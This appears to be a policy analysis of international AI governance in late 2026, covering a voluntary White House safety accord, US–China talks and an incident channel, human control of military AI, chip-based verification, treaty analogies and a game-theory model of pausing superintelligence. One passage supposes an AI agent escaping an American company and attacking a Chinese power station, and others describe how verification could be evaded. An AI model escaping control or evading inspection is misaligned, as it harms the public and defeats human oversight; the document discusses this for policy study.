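On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check this monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

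At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

The accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. A developer may therefore learn very little from its rivals' audits about whether they are being careful.

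Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. In Gan's model, even if audits led every developer to spend five times as much on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would cancel out between a quarter and a third of the benefit by going faster. The risk would still fall considerably, but the model assumes that the audits work, so it can't show whether they will.

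The accord suggests that governments might later turn its steps into law, which would make them binding but wouldn't limit speed. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between states can reduce hostility and the risk that one side misreads the other. In May 2026 China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The two governments had held the first round by late September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

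The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents when Xi visited Washington that month. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release.

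A direct line between the American and Chinese governments could be valuable if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station. Without a warning, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

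Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier position. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

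Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US government restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Keeping people in military decisions

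Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing which truck to attack, while the second might cover only the decision to start a war.

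VOA reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. According to Chinese state media, Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports no comment from him about military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

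It is also unclear how involved a person would have to be. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. People approved the targets on the first day of the war against Iran, so the American strike on the school in Minab might well have complied with even the wider version. To protect civilians, a rule would have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must have. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's report that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

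At a meeting in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. It has no inspections either, but it is much clearer, and they probably gave up little by making it because neither leader would want software to be able to start a nuclear war. Keeping people in control of ordinary strikes would mean giving up more, since an army that waits for a person to approve a strike may miss its target.

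### What inspectors could count

Missiles are easier to inspect than AI models because they are large and can't be duplicated by copying a file. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch. Inspectors also monitored a missile factory in each country for years, checking what came out.

Inspectors could monitor AI development most easily by counting chips. A few factories make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner claims. Smuggled chips and secret data centres would be the main gaps.

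But counting chips doesn't reveal how they are used. Under the common rule in Gan's model, developers keep all their chips but use almost none of them for capability research, so a data centre that obeyed the rule would look the same from outside as one that broke it. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record evidence of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the developer had described it honestly. But countries would have to let inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets, and would be most reluctant to do so in military data centres.

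Inspections also become harder as training methods improve. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips today and researchers halve that number every year. In three years, a cheater would need only 6,250 chips, which are much easier to hide.

A promise to keep people in control of weapons is even harder to verify. Inspectors might find that a drone waits for a person's approval before it attacks, but its owner could remove that step with a software update after they left. Inspectors would need records of real attacks that showed who approved each one and what that person saw, and armies are unlikely to share those with a rival.

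### Two bans without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, each side prefers to comply only if it expects the other to comply, so that assumption would be reason enough to cheat.

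A 1995 treaty bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It has largely held, even though it has no inspectors. The United States cancelled a laser weapon that year, and China, which had been offering a portable blinding laser for sale, later joined the treaty. No army is known to have used such weapons widely in war.

Neither the ban on blinding laser weapons nor the Biological Weapons Convention has inspectors, so inspections can't explain why the first has held while the Soviet Union broke the second. An army that already has rifles and artillery gains little from blinding its enemies, and doctors would soon recognise the injuries if it did. Germ weapons seemed far more valuable to Soviet leaders, who could hide the work behind vaccine research.

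A ban on superintelligence would resemble the ban on germ weapons more than the one on blinding lasers, because the expected prize is enormous and the same data centres have harmless uses. Like the laser ban, a ban on weapons that choose human targets would forbid a specific kind of weapon. But armies already want autonomy to get round jamming, and a wrecked drone seldom shows whether a person or software chose its target.

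### When a state would stop for its own sake

Sceptics say any pause helps whoever cheats, because the honest side stops while the other carries on in secret. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites the head of Alibaba, who announced plans to invest over $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

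Roussel and colleagues, who discuss this argument, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to pause out of self-interest. In their model, each of two states can race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause until it can build superintelligence safely. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a disaster costs both states *C*. If the two are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three cases:

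- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, so this is an assurance game.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

For example, at *C* = 1 a disaster is as bad as a safe victory is good. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that cheats raises its chance of winning to 82%, and cheating is worth 0.57 after accounting for the risk of disaster. At *C* = 5, however, cheating is worth only 0.08, so a state would be better off pausing even if nobody could catch it cheating.

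Detection matters most when *C* is low. Suppose the other state sometimes discovers the cheating at once and starts racing too. At *C* = 1, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If a disaster is no worse than losing to the rival (*C* = 0), the chance has to be about 72%. The sceptics are therefore right about a state that fears defeat as much as disaster and expects to go undetected, but their argument is much weaker if losing control would also ruin the winner.

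Narrowing the gap between winning and losing also helps. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of victory, the limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The trailing state may be harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states raced or both paused. The leader would then pause whatever its rival did, but the trailing state would keep racing unless *C* were above 3.9, because taking risks is its only real chance of winning. China's refusal to accept a slowdown that would keep it behind fits this pattern.

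The model lets states choose only once, so it leaves out the possibility that they slow down in stages or respond to each other's releases. It also assumes that a pause ends with a safe superintelligence, which nobody can guarantee. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

A state's decision depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is, whatever the real danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, and government actions such as Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order, which shows how quickly a government's view of the danger can change.
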